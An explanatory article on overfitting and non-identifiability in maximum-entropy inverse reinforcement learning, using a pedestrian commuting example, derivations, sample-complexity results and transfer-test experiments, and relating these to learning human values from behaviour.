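# Overfitting in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and what it means for learning human values from behaviour

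## What it means to learn a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of using a record of an agent's behaviour to work out what the agent, human or machine, wants. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives a numerical score to each situation, or to each action in each situation, according to how desirable it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer writes down the reward and a program finds, largely by trial and error, behaviour that earns a lot of it. IRL works in the opposite direction and infers the reward from behaviour, as Arora and Doshi explain in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Roboticists use it to teach machines tasks that are easier to show than to describe. Economists use a closely related method to predict how people will respond to a new tax, and some AI safety researchers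 hope IRL can help machines learn human values.

Suppose Anna walks to work across a town. Each corner is a *state*, and the street she takes from it is an *action*. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. A street usually leads where the map shows, but one morning in five the gates on Station Road stay down and she is stuck on the near side of the tracks. Anna's *reward function* might subtract one point for every minute of walking and two more for a stretch beside heavy traffic, and add one for a stretch under trees. Her *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state; for example, at the church she turns left nine times in ten. A record of one morning's walk, as a sequence of corners and turns, is a *demonstration*, and Anna is the *demonstrator*. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", even when no special skill is involved.

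What Anna cares about is the total over the whole walk, so an ugly street can be worth taking if it leads somewhere good. In symbols, she wants a policy with a high expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call the whole package of states, actions, dynamics and reward a Markov decision process, or MDP. Anyone who has the whole package can, at least in principle, compute Anna's best policy. In the inverse problem the reward is missing. The analyst has the map, the habits of the level crossing and a stack of recorded walks, and looks for the reward that best explains the walks. This takes some care, because a turn into an ugly street is no sign that Anna likes ugly streets.

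Route choice was also one of the first large applications. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. The demonstrations were GPS traces of roughly 13,000 trips by 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. The fitted weights can be expressed in seconds. Each extra road segment on a route, for instance, added a penalty of 1.4 seconds to those from the other counts. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the weights do not depend on the driver's destination, which is a limited form of the assumption that a reward carries over from one goal to another. This let them pool trips with different destinations.

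Later applications are far bigger. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps system that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. A reward with that many parameters has far more room to memorise particular journeys than one with 22, though the dataset was also very large.

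Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem for machine learning in 1998, in *Learning agents for uncertain environments*. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived three algorithms for it, two for when the analyst knows the demonstrator's entire policy and one for the more realistic case of a finite set of recorded trajectories. Economists have inferred preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Russell's 1998 paper cites some of their work, including a paper by John Rust on whether people behave according to Bellman's principle of optimality (the principle behind solving such problems step by step). Rawat and Rust show that the two fields ended up with nearly the same equations. The fields differ in how they explain why Anna does not do the same thing every day. Economists attribute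 the variation to things she can see and the analyst cannot, while IRL usually treats her policy as itself partly random.

### Why infer a reward when one could copy the person?

Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to use Anna's walks. It trains a policy directly to copy her actions, so the policy learns to predict which way she turns at each corner. Unlike IRL, it needs neither a model of the dynamics nor the assumption that Anna is trying to achieve anything. It also avoids the planning problem, which IRL usually has to solve repeatedly while it searches for a reward.

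One reason to learn a reward rather than clone behaviour is that a clone's mistakes can compound. After one wrong turn, the clone is at a corner missing from the records, so it guesses and may well drift further off course. The larger reason is that the environment can change. Suppose the council closes the footbridge. The copied policy still turns left towards the bridge, because Anna always did. A program with her reward function can use the new map to plan another route. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, make the general point that even a slight change in the environment is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward stays the same and at most needs extending to new states.

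The standard statement of this hope comes from Ng and Russell, who in 2000 called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A person's route preferences might take only a few lines to describe, while a policy has to list what to do at every corner, so the preferences seem more likely to apply in another town. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability* (2025) still gives a succinct and transferable representation of an agent's preferences as the main strength of learning rewards.

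Economists also infer preferences from behaviour in the hope of predicting what people would do under new conditions. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data were little help in predicting the effects of a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how a team that included Rust estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what they would do under others. In the model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon emissions. These predictions assume that consumers' preferences would stay the same when the taxes changed.

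This argument applies to the *true* reward function, but IRL produces only an estimate of it. Anna's actual preferences would presumably still hold if a footbridge closed. The estimate, however, is fitted to a limited number of walks in one town, and it need not be short or portable even if the true reward function is.

Maximum-entropy IRL, the most popular family of IRL methods, models better-rewarded behaviour as exponentially more likely and picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that these methods learn rewards that overfit the demonstrations. In a simple navigation task, the fitted reward was high along the demonstrated paths and low nearly everywhere else, so it gave a new policy starting elsewhere almost no guidance. Such a reward is close to a copy of the demonstrated behaviour. If IRL usually produces rewards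 like this, the main reason for preferring it to behavioural cloning is gone. The question is then when a fitted reward holds beyond the demonstrations, and what an analyst can do when it does not.

### Two ways for a learned reward to fail

"The reward does not transfer" can describe two different problems, and it helps to see each in Anna's town before turning to the algebra.

Suppose the analyst has recorded ten walks. On three of them Anna went down Mill Lane, once to post a letter, once to avoid a dog and once for no reason. Over a year she goes that way perhaps one morning in fifty. But if the reward function has a separate adjustable number for every corner, the best fit to these ten walks gives Mill Lane a high number, and a policy trained on that reward will take detours to visit it. The reward function has overfitted to the particulars of a small sample. A few hundred more walks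 would bring the number down, and a reward function with fewer adjustable numbers might not have given Mill Lane a high reward in the first place.

Now suppose that in Anna's part of town the greener of two routes is always the quicker one too, by a matching margin. A reward that counts only minutes and one that counts only trees then predict exactly the same walks. Later, Anna's employer moves across town, where the quick route follows a ring road and the green route goes through a park. The two rewards now predict different walks, and the analyst cannot tell from the earlier records which reward is right. This is an example of non-identifiability, where several rewards predict the same behaviour and even unlimited data of that kind cannot distinguish between them.

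Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell called "degeneracy" and treated as a key issue in 2000. A trivial example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that certain differences between rewards, such as multiplying every number by the same positive constant, never change which policy is best. Other differences do change it, perhaps only in states the demonstrator never entered, and those are the ones that matter when someone uses the reward in a new environment.

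Overfitting and ambiguity can look identical to an engineer. In both cases the reward reproduces the recorded walks, but a policy trained on it somewhere new does the wrong thing. With an endless supply of demonstrations of the same kind, the errors due to overfitting would shrink away, but the ambiguity would remain.

The literature does not always distinguish overfitting from ambiguity. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant "avoid liquids near water-sensitive objects". The paper describes such errors as overfitting to surface correlations in limited data. But if every demonstration includes a full cup and a laptop, the problem is ambiguity, because a thousand more like them would fit both readings equally well. A different scene would help,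 such as one with a dry stapler near the laptop or a cup near a phone.

Some cases are borderline. If the records contain no walk through the streets behind the railway station, the reward fitted there is largely guesswork. If Anna goes there now and then, the analyst needs more data, but if she never does, recording more of her ordinary mornings won't show what she thinks of those streets. This distinction matters for interpreting the result that Szot and colleagues call overfitting, because the new starting points in their navigation test did not overlap with those in the demonstrations.

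Overfitting and ambiguity have different remedies, so mistaking one for the other wastes effort. More walks along the same streets, or a simpler reward function, can reduce overfitting. Resolving ambiguity generally requires a different kind of information, such as behaviour under changed conditions, answers to direct questions, or an outside assumption. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that demonstrations from a single environment entangle information about the reward with the structure of that environment. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward, learned from city driving, mixes up what drivers want with how city traffic moves. The car may do well in town and fail on country roads.

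### Behaviour as evidence about human values

The basic case for learning values by observation is that people find it hard to write down what they want, but their everyday behaviour provides evidence of it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a useful AI system must understand and act on human values and preferences, and offers IRL as a way round the difficulty of specifying them. The evidence can also be inexpensive to collect. Gleave and Toyer mention that car manufacturers can learn from their own customers' driving.

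Some critics question the inference from behaviour to values itself. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces it to revealed preference theory, the economic doctrine that choices reveal what a person values, and objects that AI researchers have largely adopted that doctrine without considering alternatives. It makes the same objection to the methods that train language models on people's preferences between answers. People also make mistakes and change their minds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discuss a film recommender observing a user who has not yet discovered that she likes thrillers, so her early choices are poor evidence of her taste.

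Even if people have stable reward functions and pursue them competently, the transfer problem remains. Proposals to align AI by observing people assume that the inferred goal will hold in situations where the system has not observed them. Without a goal that transfers in this way, an assistant could only repeat what its user had already shown it.

Having a large amount of human behaviour to learn from helps if learned rewards go wrong mainly through overfitting, but does very little if they go wrong mainly through non-identifiability. For example, two accounts of what commuters want can agree on a billion ordinary commutes on today's roads, yet predict different routes once the roads change.

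## Fitting a reward by maximum entropy, and where overfitting enters

More data fixes overfitting but not ambiguity, so it matters how each arises when fitting a reward. Maximum-entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL) began as a way to choose among the many explanations that fit the same demonstrations. Its derivation shows where the method protects against overfitting and where it doesn't.

### From matched averages to maximum likelihood

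The method starts from features, which are quantities the analyst can count along a route, such as minutes of walking or busy roads crossed. Write f(τ) for the list of totals along a route τ, and assume that Anna's total reward for the route is a weighted sum of them:

R(τ) = θ · f(τ) = θ₁f₁(τ) + θ₂f₂(τ) + …

The analyst doesn't know the weights θ, but if the assumption holds, any policy with the same average feature totals as Anna earns the same average reward, whatever her weights are. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) show in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that if a policy's list of averages is within a distance ε of Anna's, and the weight vector has length at most 1, then their average rewards differ by at most ε.

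But many kinds of behaviour share the same averages. Suppose three routes to the station differ only in the number of busy roads to cross: none, one or two. Anna averages half a busy-road crossing per morning. She could do this by taking the quietest route three times in four and the busiest one otherwise, or by splitting her mornings evenly between the quietest route and the middle one.

MaxEnt IRL picks the pattern with the highest entropy, −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Here, that pattern takes the three routes 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 percent of the time. Gleave and Toyer mention a game-theoretic justification for this choice. If an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the maximum-entropy distribution gives the smallest expected prediction loss.

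In this solution each busy road multiplies a route's probability by the same factor, about 0.43. That is a general property. To maximise entropy under constraints, attach a multiplier θ to each feature average and another, μ, to the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero gives

−log p(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + μ = 0

and therefore

p(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(τ)) over all routes.

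The partition function, Z, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers were introduced to enforce the match, and they also serve as the reward weights. In the example, the weight on a busy road is log 0.43, or −0.83, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. Economists call the same formula the multinomial logit and, as Rawat and Rust explain, derive it by assuming a particular probability distribution for the influences the analyst can't observe.

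It remains to find the weights. Under the exponential formula, the mean log-probability of the demonstrations is θ · f̄ − log Z(θ), where f̄ is the average of their feature totals. Now put the formula back into the constrained entropy problem. The result is log Z(θ) − θ · f̄, the same expression with its sign reversed, and the correct multipliers are the ones that minimise it. So choosing the most random behaviour that matches the averages is equivalent to choosing the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Either way, the loss is

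L(θ) = −(mean reward of the demonstrations) + log Z(θ).

The term log Z acts as a smoothed maximum of the reward available on all routes. Adding the same amount to every route's reward therefore changes nothing, and the loss falls only when the demonstrated routes gain on the alternatives. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

f̄ − E[f(τ)] = demonstrated feature counts − predicted feature counts,

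where the prediction uses the current weights. The program guesses some weights, works out which routes they predict, raises the weight of any feature that Anna's walks contain more of than predicted, lowers the others, and repeats. For weighted sums of features the loss is convex, so this procedure cannot get stuck in a false minimum. It stops when the predicted averages equal the demonstrated ones.

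### When actions have uncertain results

So far, Anna's choice of route has determined where she ends up, but on Station Road it doesn't, because the gates stay down one morning in five. Gammelli and colleagues note that the plain exponential formula holds only when each action has a single certain result. To account for chance, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiplied each trajectory's probability by the probabilities of the chance events along it. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the argument behind this method as heuristic.

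Suppose Station Road is worth +1 to Anna when the gates are up and −4 when they are down, while the footbridge is always worth 0. Station Road's average is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, the same as the footbridge's. The repaired formula gives Station Road a weight of 0.8e¹ + 0.2e⁻⁴, about 2.18, against 1 for the footbridge, so it predicts that she takes Station Road 69 percent of the time. It also predicts that the gates are down on about one in 600 of the mornings she goes that way, when the true figure is one in five.

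The formula reweights whole trajectories, so it raises the probability of lucky outcomes as well as good choices. Gleave and Toyer describe the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking. An analyst who fits this model to someone who takes sensible care at level crossings will infer a distorted reward.

Snoswell and colleagues later found a cleaner derivation of the 2008 formula. Of all the distributions that match the feature averages, the formula gives the one closest to the environment's own dynamics in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This justifies the formula rigorously, but the predicted odds at the crossing can still differ from the real ones. They also found that the published algorithms compute the predicted counts only approximately, which the original authors confirmed, and that most online implementations copied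 the approximation. In their experiments, an exact algorithm learned better rewards. An old implementation can therefore produce a poor reward for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations.

The more common solution comes from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in Anna's choices, each considered in the light of what she knows when she makes it:

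H = E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that her policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ. The entropy of whole trajectories equals this quantity plus the randomness of the environment, so maximising it creates a bonus for actions with uncertain results. Causal entropy leaves the environment's part out. The best policy then follows from a calculation that works backwards from the end of the walk:

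Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here s′ is the next state, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on, and V(s) is a smoothed maximum of those values. The result is the *soft-optimal policy*, which maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, so that worse actions are rarer but still possible. For the level crossing, it correctly gives even odds. When every action has only one possible result, the calculation reproduces the exponential formula, and V at the starting state equals log Z.

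When actions have uncertain results, matching averages and maximising likelihood can disagree on small samples. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the two agree when the data are unlimited, but that on a finite dataset the guarantee needs deterministic dynamics. Suppose the gates happened to be down on four of ten recorded crossings, when two would be typical. The matching method can reproduce the extra waiting only by underestimating how much Anna dislikes waiting. Maximum likelihood scores each of her choices given her situation at the time, so the gates being down unusually often doesn't count as evidence about her preferences.

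When the dynamics are random, the matching loss is still convex but the maximum-likelihood loss generally is not, which weakens the apparent case for maximum likelihood. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute in such environments.

### From weighted sums to neural networks

A weighted sum requires the analyst to know in advance which features matter. The likelihood view lets the analyst replace the sum with any adjustable function of states and actions, including a neural network. The gradient keeps the same form, but the reward's derivatives with respect to its parameters replace the feature counts. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this general gradient as a comparison of two averages, one over the demonstrations and one over the current policy's trajectories.

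Gleave and Toyer point out that when the reward is non-linear, the fit can no longer be justified as the most random behaviour with matching features, though it seems to work well in practice. Maximum Entropy Deep IRL, one of the first extensions to non-linear rewards, learned rewards from images in small grid worlds. Guided Cost Learning and Adversarial IRL then applied the approach to simulated robots with continuous movements.

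These larger problems made Z hard to compute. In a town with a modest number of corners, a program can get it by working backwards through the map. For a robot arm with continuous joint angles there are far too many trajectories. Szot and colleagues describe the usual way round this: train a policy on the current reward, sample M trajectories from it, and estimate

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τᵢ)) / q(τᵢ)

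where q(τᵢ) is the probability that the policy produces trajectory τᵢ. Training then alternates between improving the policy on the current reward and updating the reward from the policy's samples. Adversarial IRL does something similar with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell demonstrations from the learner's own behaviour.

Dividing by q corrects for the policy favouring some trajectories over others, but not for trajectories missing from the sample. The "predicted" half of the gradient now depends on which trajectories the learner has sampled.

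### Where overfitting enters

Snoswell and colleagues call the result of MaxEnt IRL the "most non-committal" reward consistent with the demonstrations. Unlike a preference for simple curves in ordinary statistics, the entropy term mostly doesn't guard against overfitting, because it applies to the predicted behaviour and not to the reward. The method picks the most spread-out behaviour that matches the features, but nothing in the objective limits how many weights the reward has or how large they grow.

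The more features there are, the fewer distributions over routes match them all. If every route has its own feature, the only distribution that matches is the observed frequencies, so maximising entropy doesn't change the result.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a more general version of this. Let β be the weight on the entropy bonus, and consider all rewards of the form β log p(a | s), where p ranges over some class of policies. Fitting a reward from this class by the matching method is the same problem as fitting p directly to the demonstrator's actions by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. The equivalence holds on finite data as well as in the limit. A reward function flexible enough to include this class can therefore end up as the logarithm of a cloned policy, scaled by β. Any hope that a reward will transfer better than a policy has to rest on restrictions the analyst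 puts on the reward, because the maximum-entropy principle doesn't supply them.

Limiting the size of the weights does more to prevent overfitting than maximizing entropy does, though people might expect entropy to do this. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a very tight limit forces most actions to have similar probabilities, so the designer can use the limit to set how far to trust the demonstrations.

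Without a cap or a penalty, the method matches the observed averages exactly, including the noise that comes from recording only a handful of walks. Suppose four routes, A, B, C and D, all reach Anna's office. The analyst records four walks, three along A and one along B, and fits a separate reward for each route. The gradient for each route is its observed share minus its predicted share, so the gradients are all zero only when the predictions are 75, 25, 0 and 0 percent. Since A is three times as probable as B, its reward must be higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. No finite reward can bring the predicted share of C or D to zero, so every update lowers their rewards further, toward minus infinity. In practice, their final values depend on when the programmer stops the run.

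A penalty on large rewards changes the picture. Take the mean log-likelihood and subtract 0.1/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. At the optimum, each route's reward equals ten times the gap between its observed and predicted shares, which gives these values:

| Route | Recorded walks | Probability, no penalty | Reward, with penalty | Probability, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.62 |
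| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.78 | 0.08 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.78 | 0.08 |

Suppose Anna is indifferent and picks a route at random each morning. There are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely sequences of four walks. Only 24 include all four routes, and 88, or 34 percent, leave out at least two. So about a third of the time, the fit without a penalty would assign zero probability to at least half of the routes, even though Anna has no preference. The penalised fit in the table would also be wrong about her, since it gives A a probability of 62 percent when the truth is 25 percent, but it gives C and D some probability.

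More walks help a good deal. For an indifferent walker, the standard error of each route's share is about 22 percentage points with four walks and about 2 with 400. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a more general bound on the chance of missing a state entirely. If the demonstrator can visit S states, and each appears in a single demonstration with probability at least p, then the chance that N demonstrations miss at least one state is at most S(1 − p)ᴺ. If we treat the four routes as states and all four are equally likely, 16 walks bring the bound below 5 percent. If Anna takes one of them only one morning in fifty, as she does Mill Lane, reaching that level takes 217 walks.

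These errors are overfitting in the strict sense, since they shrink as the records accumulate. It is harder to say whether the way the updates treat unvisited states also counts as overfitting. Each update raises the reward where the demonstrations go and lowers it where the learner goes, so a state that neither visits gets no direct update. If the reward is a table with one number per state, the number for that state stays at its starting value. If the reward is a neural network, updates for visited states also change the rewards of unvisited ones, which then depend on how the network extrapolates.

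In Szot and colleagues' navigation task, the fitted reward was high only near the demonstrated paths, whereas a useful reward would have risen as the agent got closer to the goal from any direction. The training objective only requires that demonstrated behaviour score better than the learner's, and high reward along the paths is enough for that. Once the learner reproduces the paths, the demonstrated and predicted terms cancel and fitting stops, however uninformative the reward is elsewhere. Szot and colleagues acknowledge that this is fine for someone who only wants to imitate the demonstrator.

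In the four-route example, the exact Z includes every route, so the rewards of C and D keep falling for as long as the program runs. With a sampled Z, a route's reward stops falling once the learner stops sampling that route. The final reward away from the demonstrated paths therefore depends partly on which routes the learner sampled during training and when it stopped, which makes it strange to interpret that reward as a person's preferences.

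As with the streets behind the railway station, extra walks correct these values only if Anna sometimes goes there.

### How the error shrinks with more demonstrations

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that earlier guarantees for IRL had the error in the fitted loss falling in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so reducing the error tenfold required a hundred times as many demonstrations. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that the error falls in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many are enough. This holds for both the squared error in the weights and the excess KL divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learner's, which is the part of the divergence that better weights could remove.

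The error also depends on the complexity of the reward. It is about d*/n, where d* is an "effective dimension" that measures how much the feature totals vary between demonstrations relative to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the dynamics are deterministic and the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some reward in the class, d* is the number of features times the entropy weight β, so doubling the number of features doubles the squared error. A matching lower bound shows that no other estimator can do substantially better in that setting. With random dynamics, d* can be larger, which is consistent with the unlucky gates example.

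In the proof, as in the four-route example, overfitting in the linear case comes from sampling noise in the demonstrations' average features, which carries over to the weights. The loss on a finite dataset differs from its ideal version only through the gap between these averages and the demonstrator's true averages. With enough data, the error in the weights is at most about 1.6 times that gap, with both measured on suitable scales.

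Behavioural cloning can achieve the same d/n rate when a policy with d parameters describes the demonstrator well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, leaving computation aside, IRL has the statistical advantage when the demonstrator has a simple reward but a policy that is hard to write down, and cloning has it in the reverse case. This seems right, and it means IRL's advantage in small samples depends on the analyst choosing a suitably small class of rewards.

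The Pittsburgh taxi model had about 590 trips for each of its 22 weights. The Google Maps system had 110 million trips, which is less reassuring than it sounds because that is only about 0.3 trips for each parameter. These ratios are a rough guide. The theory doesn't transfer directly, because one trip contains many choices and a penalty can make the effective number of parameters far smaller than the nominal one.

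For more flexible rewards there is an analysis by Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Their procedure has two stages. It first estimates the demonstrator's policy by penalised maximum likelihood, which amounts to behavioural cloning, and then works back from the logarithms of the estimated probabilities to a reward. The squared error of that reward is at most roughly

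D log N / N + approximation error

up to constants, where N is the number of recorded steps and D measures the complexity of the policy class. The approximation error is what remains when no policy in the class fits the demonstrator. Successive steps of one walk resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent observations would, and the bound grows with the time the process takes to forget where it started.

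When the analyst assumes only that the demonstrator's values vary smoothly across a state space with d dimensions, the squared error falls roughly as N to the power −2b/(2b + d), where b measures the smoothness. If b = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as many steps in two dimensions and 64 times as many in twenty. Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so a better estimator won't help much unless the analyst can assume more about the problem.

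Both analyses rule out the runaway rewards of the four-route example by assumption. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the weights. Belomestny and colleagues require every candidate policy to give every action at least a fixed probability. Each assumption acts as a mild form of the penalty that the plain method lacks.

How Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure error matters even more for anyone who wants to use the reward in a new setting. Their measure gives little weight to changes in the reward that barely affect behaviour in the demonstrated setting. If the green route through Anna's town is nearly always the quick one, her walks show how much greenness and speed together appeal to her, but give little evidence of how much each does separately. A large mistake about the separate amounts would add little to the error that the bound limits, but it could matter a great deal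 in another town.

Belomestny and colleagues average the error over states, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits each one, so the streets behind the railway station, where Anna never goes, don't count. Their method also estimates just one of the many rewards that would produce the same policy, chosen by a least-squares rule. With enough data the estimate converges on that reward, whether or not it is Anna's actual one.

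## Testing whether the reward works beyond the demonstrations

None of these guarantees covers a move to another town. To find out whether a fitted reward works elsewhere, the analyst has to try it elsewhere. The standard transfer test has four steps:

1. Freeze the reward, so that nothing in the new setting can change it.
2. Change the starting points, the goals or the dynamics.
3. Train a new policy from scratch in the new setting, using only the frozen reward.
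4. Score the new policy on the true task, for example by how close it gets to the goal.

The last step is possible in most experiments because the demonstrator is a program that the researchers trained on a reward they wrote, but nobody has such a reward for Anna.

Starting from scratch matters because most methods train a policy while they fit the reward. That policy learned from a reward that kept changing, so its performance doesn't show whether the final reward can train a new policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that a method whose reward can't train a new policy has only learned a policy.

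*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines success under changed dynamics as agreement between the best policy for the learned reward and the best policy for the demonstrator's true reward. An experiment can only approximate this, because training may not find the best policy. A low score can therefore mean that the reward is wrong or that training failed to find a good policy for it.

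Some extra runs help to tell these apart. Training a new policy on the frozen reward in the *original* setting shows whether the reward can train a policy at all. Training one on the true reward in the new setting shows how well the training method can do there. Running a cloned policy in the new setting gives a baseline, and a learned reward that does no better is not worth the extra work. Beating this baseline may not show much, because a clone's behaviour in a new environment can be meaningless, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* illustrates.

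Some tests are less strict than this. For example, *ConTraIRL* (2026) tests its rewards on unseen combinations of dynamics and goals, but gives the method a fifth of the states from one demonstration in the target setting. A reward that works in one new setting may also still fail in another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees that hold for any dynamics, but these require demonstrations under several different dynamics.

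### Why good imitation and good predictions are not enough

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to hold back some of the data. The analyst could fit a reward to 200 of Anna's walks and check how much probability it gives to another 50. This is a good test for overfitting because a reward that overvalues Mill Lane predicts detours that the held-out walks don't contain, and so gives those walks less probability.

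Testing on held-out walks can't detect ambiguity, though. In Anna's part of town, the minutes-only and trees-only rewards get identical scores, however many walks the analyst holds back.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a smaller example. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A. If A becomes unreachable, it heads for C, the worst of the three. Changed dynamics can expose a mistake in the same way. In one of the paper's grid worlds, two rewards have the same best policy when every move succeeds. When the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for one of them has it take a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4.

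Training a policy also changes which states matter. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that a test set only shows that the reward is accurate on similar data, whereas a policy trained on the reward goes wherever the learned reward is high. If the reward is too high on a street that Anna never uses, her held-out walks won't reveal the error, but a new policy may well take that street.

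Good imitation can be just as misleading, because the learned reward may still fail to train a new policy. Gleave and colleagues used adversarial IRL (AIRL), the discriminator-based method, to fit a reward in a maze where the agent has to get round a wall. The policy that AIRL trained alongside the reward scored −5.4, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. But new policies trained on the finished reward averaged −27.3 over nine runs in the same maze, so the reward had failed even before the maze changed. After the researchers moved the wall, new policies scored −22.7.

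### The tests that found overfitting

Most of the direct evidence that maximum-entropy rewards overfit comes from Szot and colleagues. In their simplest task, an agent moves on a plane towards a goal at the centre. They fitted a reward to four five-step demonstrations, one from each corner, and then used it to train new policies from starting points that did not overlap with the original ones. Each new policy trained for 5 million steps, as many as the fitting had used.

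They compared AIRL, guided cost learning and an exact version of MaxEnt IRL, which computes Z by dividing the plane into cells. They also tested f-IRL, which matches how often the demonstrator visits each state, and their own method, BC-IRL, which adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it copies the demonstrated actions more closely. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over three runs (their formula squares the distance).

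| Method | Policy trained during fitting | New policy, original starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| Exact MaxEnt | none | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

BC-IRL clearly did best, but the other four methods did not all fail in the same way. Guided cost learning reproduced the demonstrations perfectly during fitting, yet its final reward could not train a new policy even from the original starts. Exact MaxEnt did about as badly on the original starts as on the new ones, so neither result is much evidence about transfer. The clearest transfer failure is f-IRL, which went from 0.08 on the original starts to 1.04 on the new ones, with a fairly small spread.

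AIRL's result is less reliable than it looks. Szot and colleagues describe the ± figures as standard errors, but 0.78 can't be a standard error across three runs, because distances are never negative and the standard error of three non-negative numbers can't exceed their mean. If the figure is the standard deviation between runs, two runs must have ended within about 0.2 of the goal and the third about 1.4 away. By the same reasoning, two of the exact MaxEnt runs ended almost on the goal and one about 1.1 away. The contrast between 0.04 and 0.53 would then be due to one bad run in three.

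More training also removed most of AIRL's deficit. After 15 million steps, three times the original budget, the agent trained on its reward got to within 0.08 ± 0.01 of the goal, as close as it did from the original starts. In the plot of the fitted reward, the high values along the four demonstrated paths formed an X whose arms crossed at the goal, so the highest point was only 0.04 from the centre. An agent that started between the arms had to stumble on one before it could learn much, which is why it needed the extra training. So AIRL's reward had roughly the right optimum but lacked guidance on how to reach it.

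A correct reward can fail in the same way. Szot and colleagues added an obstacle to make the task harder, then tried a hand-written reward given only for reaching the goal. Policies trained on it got no closer to the goal. A hand-written reward for progress towards the goal worked better than the reward BC-IRL learned. Failing the transfer test within a fixed budget is therefore weak evidence that a reward describes the task wrongly.

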